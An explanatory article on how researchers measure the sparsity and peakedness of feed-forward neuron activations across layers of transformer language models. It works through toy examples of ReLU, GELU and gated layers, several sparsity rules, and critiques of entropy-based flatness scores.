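# Layer-wise sparsity and peakedness of feed-forward neurons in language models

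## What is a feed-forward neuron, and what does it mean for one to fire?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The tokens pass through a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer (also called the MLP), which works on each token separately. For each token, the feed-forward layer computes several thousand numbers, each of which is the activation of one neuron. Many activations may be at or near zero while a few are large. Sparsity describes how few neurons are active, and peakedness describes how far the largest activations stand out from the rest. Both change between the first layer and the last, and researchers use these changes as clues to what the layers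 do.

In the standard design, feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. For a token vector of width d, each attention layer has about 4d² weights and each feed-forward layer has 8d².

### The path of one token

Take a single token somewhere in a sentence. The model first looks up a learned vector for it, the embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every later step adds to. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer as two additions:

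after attention = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

after feed-forward = (after attention) + f(after attention)

Only attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward function f takes only the current token's vector as input, though by then that vector may carry a good deal of information about the preceding text. (Models also rescale the vector before each step, which the equations omit.) After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

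Layers only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers affect each other only through it. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

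### The layer as a sum over neurons

The original feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function s between them. The first matrix expands the input x into a wide hidden vector, s acts on each entry of that vector separately, and the second matrix brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. Written out neuron by neuron, and without the constant bias terms that some models include, this is

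f(x) = Σᵢ s(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here kᵢ holds the weights of neuron i in the first matrix and vᵢ its weights in the second. The dot product kᵢ · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so for an input of a given length it is largest when x points the same way as kᵢ. That makes kᵢ the description of what the neuron responds to. The single number s(kᵢ · x) is the neuron's activation. The vector vᵢ is what the neuron contributes: the layer adds vᵢ to the residual stream, scaled by the activation. Training fixes kᵢ and vᵢ, and from then on only the activation varies from token to token. (Geva and colleagues read the kᵢ as keys and the vᵢ as the values of a memory, hence their title.)

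A toy layer with two inputs and three neurons shows how this works. Let s be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and let the input be x = (2, 1).

| Neuron | kᵢ | vᵢ | kᵢ · x | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (4, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 | 3 | (3, −3) |

The contributions add up to (3, −1), so the residual stream goes from (2, 1) to (5, 0). For a different token, x = (1, 2), neuron 1 does not fire, neuron 2 fires with activation 1, neuron 3 again has activation 3, and the output is (7, −3). Neuron 1 fires when the first coordinate is larger than the second, and neuron 2 fires when the second is larger, so an observer can identify which of the two tokens came in from either neuron alone. Neuron 3 has the largest activation in both cases, but it can't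 be used to distinguish the tokens because its activation is the same for both.

### Why only ReLU gives exact zeros

With ReLU, a neuron fires when its activation is above zero. Otherwise, its activation is exactly zero and it contributes nothing. Most later models have used smoother functions, for which "firing" is less clearly defined.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, started with a neuron that randomly either passes on its input z or outputs zero. It passes z on with probability Φ(z), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, so its average output is z·Φ(z), which is the GELU. GELU therefore multiplies the input by a factor that increases with z, whereas ReLU keeps or zeroes the input based only on its sign. SiLU replaces Φ(z) with another S-shaped curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to give z·σ(z). Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching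 for Activation Functions*, used an automated search through candidate formulas to find a slightly more general version of SiLU, which they named Swish.

| Input z | −5 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | −0.0000014 | −0.159 | 0.841 | 2.996 |
| SiLU | −0.033 | −0.269 | 0.731 | 2.858 |

The three functions give nearly the same output for large positive inputs but differ below zero. Φ(z) and σ(z) become very small for negative z but never reach zero, so, apart from computer rounding, z·Φ(z) and z·σ(z) are exactly zero only when z is zero. As z decreases from zero, both curves dip and then rise back toward zero, so SiLU's output is further below zero at −1 than at −5. Ramachandran and colleagues call this dip a "bump", and in an image network they trained with Swish, a large share of the function's inputs fell within it, between −5 and 0.

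Replacing ReLU with GELU in the toy layer, with x = (2, 1) as before, changes the output from (3, −1) to about (2.36, −1.31). Part of the difference comes from neuron 2, which had an activation of zero under ReLU but now has an activation of −0.159 and lowers the first coordinate by 0.63. Under GELU or SiLU, nearly every neuron has a nonzero activation on nearly every token, so deciding whether a neuron fires, or counting "active" neurons, requires choosing a threshold.

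### Gated layers

Most current models use three matrices in each feed-forward layer instead of two. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix with two, applied the nonlinearity to the output of one, and multiplied the result entry by entry with the output of the other. To keep the number of weights equal, he cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in his test model. The model's error on held-out text, measured as log-perplexity, fell from 1.677 with plain ReLU to 1.636 with the SiLU version, known as SwiGLU, and 1.633 with the GELU version. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

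As a sum over neurons, a gated layer reads

f(x) = Σᵢ s(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

and each neuron now has two sets of input weights, gᵢ and uᵢ, in place of the single kᵢ. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, give names to the four vectors that occur along the way:

- the input, x;
- the gate, with entries s(gᵢ · x);
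- the up-projection, with entries uᵢ · x;
- the intermediate vector, which is the entry-by-entry product of gate and up-projection.

The neurons of a gated layer are the entries of the intermediate vector, because these are the numbers that multiply the vᵢ. Not all papers use the names in this way. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) write out the same product in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, but they call the matrix without the nonlinearity the "gating matrix".

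In a gated layer, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative because the up-projection has no lower bound. With SiLU, a gate input of 3 and an up-projection of −2 give an activation of about −5.7, so the layer subtracts a large multiple of vᵢ. The activation can also be well away from zero when the gate is nearly closed. For example, a gate value of −0.033 times an up-projection of 20 is about −0.7. Sparsity figures for the gate and the intermediate vector of the same layer therefore measure different things, and neither vector has the exact zeros of a ReLU layer.

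### Why study single neurons at all?

A hidden vector with 4,096 entries is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and these axes are special because the nonlinearity acts along them. Ferrando and colleagues explain this with a rotation. If the layer were only two matrices in a row, one could rotate the hidden vector by any amount, build the reverse rotation into the second matrix, and get the same output from completely different "neurons". With a nonlinearity between the matrices, this no longer works. For example, ReLU turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that an activation function "breaks the symmetry" and gives the layer a privileged basis, and they reserve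 the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis.

The residual stream has no nonlinearity of this kind. Layers access it only through matrices, which can absorb any rotation, so the architecture gives no more reason to expect meaning in coordinate 512 than in a random direction. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this by rotating a real model, after changing its normalization step so that rotation would not affect it. The model's error hardly changed.

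In trained models, however, a few residual-stream coordinates do stand out, with values up to 20 times those of any other coordinate. The same three authors ruled out normalization as the cause, found strong evidence against numerical rounding, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each weight separately and so treats the axes as special. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up experiment with a small model, supports this explanation, since the effect vanished when plain gradient descent (SGD) replaced Adam. A residual-stream coordinate can therefore be extreme as a by-product of training, and its size alone is not evidence that it represents anything.

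Because neurons form a privileged basis, it makes sense to ask what an individual neuron responds to, but the answer may not be simple. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and in 2022 Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought that cleanly interpretable neurons were rare in large language models. Largely for that reason, much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features.

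Recent results give more support to the neuron as a unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked in Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that accounts for the choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They set everything outside the candidate set to its average value and checked whether the model still ranked the right verb higher. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of feed-forward output coordinates, as the rotation argument would predict. With a better method for ranking the units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behavior almost perfectly. However, the test sentences came from four simple templates, and some neurons in a small set could still have several meanings.

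Ye and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on a standard set of interpretability tests and found similar scores. On one test, which trains simple classifiers to detect properties such as sentiment, the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.876 and the autoencoder features 0.879. A model with random weights scored 0.837, so the similar scores are weaker support than they appear.

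### Detectors and combinators

Some work on depth uses its own terms for the parts of a feed-forward layer. In *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models*, Bhattacharya and Bojar (2023) call the neurons that the first matrix feeds "detectors" and use "combinators" for the second matrix, which combines the neurons' activations into an output. Their next paper, *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behavior in LLMs* (2024), uses the terms for whole halves of the layer, the detector sublayer and the combinator sublayer.

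Elsewhere, a detector is a neuron that has been shown to mark a specific pattern. Geva and colleagues describe one in the first layer of their model that responds to text ending in the word "substitutes". Every neuron belongs to the detector sublayer by position, whatever it does, but calling one a *detector neuron* requires evidence about that particular neuron. In an example from the 2023 paper, a multilingual model received a sentence beginning with "Europol", in Czech and in English, one word at a time. In layer 1, neuron 2149 had the highest activation for six of the ten resulting fragments. The list of fragments doesn't show whether this is a detector neuron for "Europol", one for official prose, or a neuron whose activation is high on almost any text, like neuron 3 in the toy layer.

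The 2024 paper also uses "neuron" for the entries of the combinator sublayer's output. It reports that in the first layer of one model, "neuron 1849" had the maximum for every fragment in every language. That entry is a coordinate of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on it, so by the rotation argument it has no special status, and a peak there could have the same cause as the outliers that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah traced to training.

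People who interpret models care about these statistics because a claim about what a neuron detects is easier to check when the neuron fires rarely. In a million tokens of text, a neuron that fires on one token in ten thousand gives 100 passages, which a person can read in full. If all 100 end in "substitutes", the neuron may detect that word, and the person can test this by writing new sentences with and without it and seeing whether the neuron fires only when the word is present. A neuron that fires on 30 percent of tokens gives 300,000 passages, and someone who reads only the 25 with the strongest activations may see a clear pattern that has little to do with the rest. A neuron that fires rarely is not necessarily a detector, since its 100 passages may have nothing in common.

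## How is sparsity measured, and when does a neuron count as active?

To measure sparsity, researchers run a model on a sample of text and record one layer's activations in a table, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. They then apply a rule that marks each entry as active (1) or inactive (0). The rules differ a good deal, but the basic quantities are the same under all of them:

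- A neuron's activation frequency is the share of ones in its column.
- Across-neuron sparsity describes the rows. It is high when few neurons fire on the same token.
- Across-token sparsity describes the columns. It is high when a neuron fires on few tokens, in other words when its activation frequency is low.
- A dead neuron has a column of zeros.

Neuroscientists call the sparseness of the rows population sparseness and that of the columns lifetime sparseness (Foldiak and Endres, 2008, *Sparse coding*). Some papers report the share of ones and others the share of zeros, so "3 percent" in one paper and "97 percent" in another can describe the same layer.

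### Two layers with the same average

Here are two very small layers, each with four neurons processing four tokens of text. In the diagonal table, each token activates a different neuron.

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Share of neurons active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| seven | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
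| Activation frequency | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | |

In the one-column table, neuron 1 fires on everything.

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Share of neurons active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| seven | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Activation frequency | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | |

Both layers are 25 percent active. The diagonal table may show four detectors, one for each word, but four tokens are far too few to be sure, since neuron 1 might fire on any animal. The one-column table shows none, because neuron 1 fires on every token and the other three are dead. Neuron 1's activation could still be larger for some words than for others, but the ones and zeros only show whether it fired.

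In a binary table with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, the average share of ones per row equals the average share of ones per column. If the table has T tokens, N neurons and M ones, a row's share is its number of ones divided by N, so the average over the T rows is M/(NT). A column's share is its number of ones divided by T, so the average over the N columns is also M/(NT). Foldiak and Endres state this result for binary activity and add that it does not hold in general for graded measures such as kurtosis.

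An average activation frequency therefore gives no information about individual neurons, even when its name suggests otherwise. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) defines lifetime sparsity as the average share of samples on which a neuron is inactive, which equals the average share of neurons that are inactive on a sample. Foldiak and Endres also mention codes in which all neurons are perfectly correlated. If all four neurons fired on "cat" and none fired on the other words, each would be highly selective and the layer would again be 25 percent active on average, but all four neurons would detect the same word.

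The standard deviation of the activation frequencies does distinguish the diagonal table from the one-column table. It is zero in the diagonal table and about 43 percentage points in the one-column table. Bhattacharya and Bojar report this standard deviation for each layer of the multilingual XGLM models, but they interpret a high value as a sign that the layer is sparse. By that standard, the one-column table is sparser, although it has no detectors and the diagonal table may have four.

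Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, checked whether T5-Base, an older Google model with ReLU and 3,072 neurons per layer, resembles the one-column table. They measured how often each neuron in the first encoder layer fired over 409,600 tokens. A few neurons fired on around half of the tokens, but about 93.5 percent fired on fewer than one in ten, and every neuron fired at least once. The other layers behaved similarly. Low averages in T5 therefore don't come from a small group of neurons that do all the firing.

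In the same data, Li and colleagues found that 99 percent of the neurons in this layer fired on more than 1 percent of tokens. That is over 4,000 times each in the sample, far too often for a neuron that detects a single uncommon word.

### Counting exact zeros, and why this fails for GELU

With ReLU, the obvious rule is that a neuron is active when its activation is above zero. Before training, about half of T5's activations are above zero, because random weights give positive and negative inputs equally often. A ReLU layer with 50 percent zeros is therefore no sparser than a random one. Li and colleagues found that after training, an average of 2.7 percent of neurons were active across all layers, or about 83 per token.

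The percentage of active neurons can also fall while their number rises, as happened when Li and colleagues trained versions of T5 with wider feed-forward layers.

Some recent models also produce exact zeros because they use squared ReLU, which squares the positive values and leaves the zeros in place. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured 92.7 percent zeros in the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H-8B, with at least 91.7 percent in each of 256 batches of text. In a much smaller model, Modded-NanoGPT, the share of zeros rose from about 50 to 82 percent during training. These figures are averages over whole tables, so they can't distinguish a diagonal pattern from a one-column pattern. The steadiness across batches can't distinguish them either, because every row in both toy tables has exactly one active neuron.

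Counting nonzero activations is misleading for GELU, because GELU turns negative inputs into small negative outputs instead of zeros. The TensorFlow documentation for *tf.keras.activations.gelu* lists an output of −0.004 for an input of −3. Suppose a neuron's input is 3 on one token in a hundred and −3 on all the others. If we count nonzero values, the neuron is active on every token, but on 99 percent of them its activation is about 740 times smaller in magnitude than on the rest. With ReLU, the same inputs would give an activation frequency of 1 percent.

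Computers produce exact zeros from GELU only through rounding or because a programmer put them in. Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.modules.gelu* contains the formula x · 0.5 · (1 + erf(x/√2)), where erf is a function that runs from −1 to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above −1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. When x is below about −5.5, erf is within half that distance of −1, so the computer rounds it to −1 and the bracket and the output become zero. The exact version of GELU in JAX, another library, uses a related function called erfc and avoids adding 1 to a number close to −1. Its output stays nonzero until it is too small for the 32-bit format to represent. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) describes code for small chips that sets GELU to zero below −3.6.

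| How GELU is computed | Exactly zero for inputs below |
|---|---|
| Mathematical definition | never |
| 32-bit, with 1 + erf | about −5.5 |
| 32-bit, with erfc | about −13 |
| Microcontroller code | −3.6 |

A neuron with an input of −4 is therefore inactive on the microcontroller and active in the other three cases.

XGLM uses GELU, and Bhattacharya and Bojar counted a neuron as active whenever its value was not zero. The average activation frequency was close to 1 except near the output. This means that the inputs to GELU were rarely negative enough for rounding to produce a zero, not that nearly every neuron contributes much to nearly every token. If a neuron has an activation frequency of 0.9, a tenth of its inputs were negative enough to produce a zero, but the frequency doesn't show how many of the others were near −3 and how many were near 3.

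One solution is to replace GELU with ReLU. Li and colleagues did this in an image model to count zeros, and its accuracy fell from 47.78 to 47.58 percent. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports on models trained with GELU and then briefly retrained with ReLU. Between 55 and 74 percent of activations became zero, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The share of negative inputs hardly changed during the conversion and closely matched the share of zeros afterward.

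That match suggests a simpler method of counting how often each neuron's input is negative in the unmodified GELU model. This is only an approximation, because GELU's small negative values still affect the layer's output, and it is less reliable in gated layers, where the up-projection can enlarge those values.

### Thresholds, top-k and top-p

Another option is to count a neuron as active when the absolute value of its activation exceeds a fixed threshold, but the threshold is hard to choose. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* uses 10⁻⁴ for one artificial classification task and 10⁻⁷ for another. A GELU neuron with an input of −5 outputs about −1.4 × 10⁻⁶, so it is inactive under the larger threshold and active under the smaller one.

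No single threshold can be right for all models, because the scale of the activations is partly arbitrary. In a gated layer, multiplying every uᵢ by 10 and dividing every vᵢ by 10 leaves the layer's output unchanged but makes every activation ten times larger, so more of them exceed the threshold.

Rules based on relative size avoid this problem. Top-k marks the k activations with the largest absolute values for each token. Szatkowski and colleagues instead use top-p, which keeps the smallest set of entries whose absolute values add up to at least a share p of the vector's total. They compare both with max-p, which keeps every entry whose absolute value is at least p times the largest one.

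Take a token with the activations 5, −3, 1, 0.5, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and 0. Their absolute values add up to 10.

| Rule | Entries kept | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Not zero | 7 | 12.5% |
| Absolute value above 0.15 | 6 | 25% |
| Max-p, p = 0.1 | 4 | 50% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 3 | 62.5% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 2 | 75% |

The largest two entries add up to 8, short of the 9 that top-p requires, so top-p also keeps the third. If all eight activations were equal, top-p at 0.9 would keep all eight and give a sparsity of zero, whereas top-2 would still give 75 percent. The researcher chooses how many neurons are active under top-k, so top-k can't measure how sparse a row is. It can still show differences between columns, because some neurons may be among the top k on many tokens and others on none. A neuron that is never among the top k would count as dead even if its activation were positive on every token.

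Top-p sparsity is sensitive to outliers, so a high value can mean either that most activations are near zero or that one is extremely large. If the 5 in the example became 500, that entry alone would exceed 90 percent of the total, and sparsity would rise to 87.5 percent even though the other seven activations had not changed. Szatkowski and colleagues found unusually high sparsity in some gate vectors of Gemma 3 27B and attributed it to such extreme values, but did not investigate further.

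None of these size-based rules accounts for the vector vᵢ that the neuron writes to the residual stream. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a long vᵢ can change the stream more than one with an activation of 5 and a short vᵢ. A neuron is guaranteed to contribute nothing only when its activation is exactly zero.

The choice between top-k and top-p matters less when the aim is to remove small activations without harming the model. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the two gave very similar accuracy at the same sparsity, and that max-p did worse in some cases. They preferred top-p because the same values of p work reasonably well across models, whereas k must be tuned for each model.

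### Critical sparsity

Sparsity can also be measured by how many activations the model can do without, rather than by which ones are small. Szatkowski and colleagues apply top-p with the same p in every layer, set the entries it does not select to zero, and test the model on nine benchmarks of reading, reasoning and general knowledge. They repeat this for a range of p values. Critical sparsity is the highest average sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99 percent of its original accuracy.

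They did this separately for the different vectors in a gated layer. The table gives critical sparsity in percent for models before instruction tuning (the further training that teaches a model to follow requests).

| Model | Intermediate | Gate | Up-projection | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59 | 29 | 40 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69 | 42 | 42 | 43 |
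| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 53 | 42 | 51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 27 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 26 | 37 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 28 | 31 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 47 | 17 | 29 | 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71 | 40 | 43 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61 | 37 | 43 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 72 | 48 | 52 | 47 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 40 | 52 | 54 |

The intermediate vector, whose entries are the neurons, tolerates the most zeros in all 13 models. This is probably because each entry is the product of a gate value and an up-projection value, so it is small when either factor is small enough. In most of these models, the gate tolerates no more zeros than the input, even though only the gate has passed through a function that shrinks negative values.

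Larger models generally tolerate more zeros, but the trend is much clearer for Gemma than for the other two families. In Llama, the intermediate figure rises by only 8 points between 1B and 8B. In Qwen, the 3B model is 10 points above the 7B model. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Qwen's depth and width do not grow evenly with size (the 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B has 28). That can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction-tuned 3B model has the same dimensions as the base 3B model, but its critical sparsity is 60 percent, equal to that of the instruction-tuned 7B model. With a tolerance of only 1 percent, small fluctuations in benchmark accuracy could probably shift the result by several points.

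Instruction tuning raises the intermediate figure from 74 to 84 percent in Gemma 3 27B and from 52 to 62 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. It falls, however, in four of the six Qwen models that Szatkowski and colleagues tested, although they describe the differences as consistent across architectures.

Critical sparsity also depends on the task. For LLaDA-8B, which gradually fills in masked words instead of generating text from left to right, the intermediate figure was 51 percent on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and 83 percent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because a method that treats each layer differently might remove more.

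These percentages are not comparable with the percentage of zeros in a ReLU model such as T5. T5 uses about 83 of its 3,072 neurons per token, and the rest are already zero. At its critical sparsity, Llama 3.1 8B keeps about 6,900 of its 14,336 neurons per token, but most of the activations that top-p removes are not zero, so removing them changes the layer's output somewhat.

Critical sparsity also describes rows, so it doesn't show whether a model that could lose half of its neurons on every token would lose the same half each time, as in the one-column table, or a different half. Szatkowski and colleagues studied LLaDA, which processes the whole text again at each step of generation, and found that the overlap between the neurons kept at the first step and those kept later declined rapidly. This is some evidence that the model was not relying on one fixed group.

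### When is a neuron dead?

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran OPT, an older family of ReLU models from Meta, on more than 20 million tokens from encyclopedia articles, code, court opinions, medical abstracts and other sources. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 percent of the neurons never fired on any of these tokens.

Voita and colleagues exclude dead neurons, which never fire, when they calculate a layer's average activation frequency, and this can raise the average considerably. If 70 percent of a layer's neurons are dead and each of the others fires on 10 percent of tokens, their method gives 10 percent, but the average over all neurons is 3 percent.

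As Voita and colleagues point out, a neuron with a column of zeros may be unable to fire at all, or it may respond to something so rare that it did not occur in the sample. The size of the sample puts a limit on how often such a neuron could fire. Suppose it fires on a share r of all tokens, and that each token is an independent trial. The probability that it stays silent on n tokens is

(1 − r)ⁿ

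To find the largest r that is still reasonably compatible with silence, set this probability to 5 percent and take logarithms:

n · ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With n = 20 million, r is about 1.5 in 10 million. A neuron that fired more often than that would have at least a 95 percent chance of firing at least once in the sample.

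A neuron firing at that limit would still fire about 150,000 times over a trillion tokens. Smaller samples give a much weaker limit, about 7 in a million for the 409,600 tokens that Li and colleagues used. The least active neuron they found in T5's first layer fired on roughly 0.001 percent of tokens, or about four times. It would probably have looked dead in a sample a hundred times smaller.

The 5 percent also applies to each neuron separately. If all 30,000 neurons in a layer fired at the limiting rate, about 1,500 would stay silent by chance. Chance can't explain why 70 percent of a layer is silent unless most of the silent neurons fire even more rarely than that.

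The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because words and topics cluster in documents. A neuron that responds to a term from maritime law may fire fifty times in one court opinion and never in thousands of other documents. If the 20 million tokens came from 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a neuron's firings occurred in only a few of them, the relevant n would be closer to 20,000. The rule would then show only that the neuron fires in fewer than about 1.5 documents in 10,000. This limit would also apply only to the kinds of text in the sample, since a neuron that responds to Finnish could never fire on English text, however much was sampled.

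The position of a token can also affect whether a neuron counts as active. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. A researcher who left out those positions would count these neurons as dead. Many other neurons fired mostly on the special token that marks the beginning of the text, and Voita and colleagues excluded this token when they looked for neurons that respond to particular words.

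## How is peakedness measured, and what do the measures respond to?

Peakedness depends on the sizes of the activations, which are lost when each activation is marked only as active or inactive. As with sparsity, researchers compute peakedness either across the neurons of a layer for one token or across tokens for one neuron, often with the same formula.

The five vectors below serve as test cases. Each lists the activations of a four-neuron layer on one token.

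| Name | Activations |
|---|---|
| Single | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Triple | (0, 1, 1, 1) |
| Graded | (0, 1, 2, 3) |
| Raised | (10, 11, 12, 13) |
| Outlier | (0, 1, 2, 30) |

Single and Outlier are clearly peaked, because one neuron far exceeds the others. Raised is clearly not, because its four activations are nearly equal.

### Activation flatness

Bhattacharya and Bojar introduced activation flatness for the XGLM models. They fed in each sentence as a series of growing prefixes and recorded every layer's activations. The score runs across neurons for each prefix, and they then add up the results for all prefixes:

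1. Rescale the layer's activations so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1: S = (x − min) / (max − min).
2. Compute −S log₂ S for every neuron.
3. Add up these terms and divide by the number of neurons.
4. Add up the results for all prefixes.

Graded becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Its four terms are 0, 0.53, 0.39 and 0, so its flatness is 0.92 / 4 = 0.23.

Bhattacharya and Bojar describe the score as the entropy of the normalized activations and interpret a low value as a sign of peakedness. However, Shannon entropy applies to probabilities, which add up to one, and the rescaled activations generally don't. To get a true entropy, one can divide each activation by their sum and compute −Σ p log₂ p from the resulting shares p.

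| Vector | Flatness | Entropy of the shares, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0 | 0 |
| Triple | 0 | 1.58 |
| Graded | 0.23 | 1.46 |
| Raised | 0.23 | 1.99 |
| Outlier | 0.11 | 0.52 |

Flatness is the same for Single and Triple because −S log₂ S is zero at both ends of the scale. Neurons at the layer's maximum or minimum therefore add nothing to the score, so it can't distinguish one neuron at the maximum from thousands. The term is largest, at 0.53, when S is about 0.37. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) noticed the same behavior in two entropy-based scores and found it odd that they favor values between 0 and 1.

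Graded and Raised also have the same flatness, because the rescaling removes any constant that all activations share. The activations in Raised differ by at most 30 percent, but the rescaling still spreads them over the whole range. This conflicts with Bhattacharya and Bojar's statement that flatness is high when all neurons return similar values. If all the activations are exactly equal, the formula divides zero by zero.

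With GELU, flatness can also rank a layer with a single active neuron as less peaked than a layer with activations of every size. GELU's lowest possible output is about −0.17, and in a layer with thousands of neurons, at least one will usually be close to that. A silent neuron, with an activation near 0, is then slightly above the bottom of the scale. If the layer's maximum is 1, the silent neuron has S = 0.17 / 1.17 ≈ 0.145 and contributes 0.40. The layer's flatness is therefore about 0.40 if one neuron fires at 1 and nearly all the others are silent, but only 0.36 if the activations are spread evenly between the minimum and the maximum.

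If the active neuron's activation grows from 1 to 5, each silent neuron's S falls to 0.033 and its contribution to 0.16, so the layer's flatness drops from about 0.40 to 0.16 even though the same neuron is firing. It is fair to call the layer more peaked after this change, but the drop is not evidence that fewer neurons fire. When flatness falls from one layer to the next, as it does through the detector sublayers of XGLM, a single growing outlier could be the reason.

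In the combinator sublayer, whose outputs can be large and positive or large and negative, the score also depends on the sign of the outlier. Suppose nearly all outputs are close to 0. Flatness is about 0.33 if the extremes are −1 and 9, but about 0.14 if they are −9 and 1, even though the second layer is the first with all its signs flipped.

Because of the last step, the totals also depend on how much text the researchers used. One prefix can add at most 0.53, so a total of 2,000 requires at least 3,770 prefixes. Bhattacharya and Bojar report totals of about 2,000 for the first combinator sublayer of the 7.5B model and about 1,000 for that of the 2.9B model. In their plots of the activations, the smaller model has a single distinct peak and the larger one does not, so the scores match the plots in this case. They attribute the peak to coordinate 218, which varied most between prefixes,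 but don't explain how this fits with coordinate 1849 having the maximum on every prefix.

### Scores that really are entropies

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), a paper on defending neural networks against manipulated inputs, applies a softmax before computing a layer's entropy. Softmax raises e to the power of each activation and divides by the total, so the results add up to one. But this makes the entropy depend on the scale of the activations. It is 1.83 bits for Single, close to the maximum of 2, and 0.002 bits for (0, 0, 0, 10). Since that scale is partly arbitrary, dividing each activation by the sum is safer. If some activations are negative, this requires using their absolute values.

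Entropy can also be computed across tokens. *The Simpler The Better* (2024) computes it from how often a single neuron is on or off. A neuron that fires on half of the inputs has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that fires on either 1 percent or 99 percent has 0.08 bits. This symmetry is a drawback when searching for detectors, but it suits the paper's aim of removing layers from a network, because a ReLU neuron that is always on adds no more nonlinearity than one that is always off.

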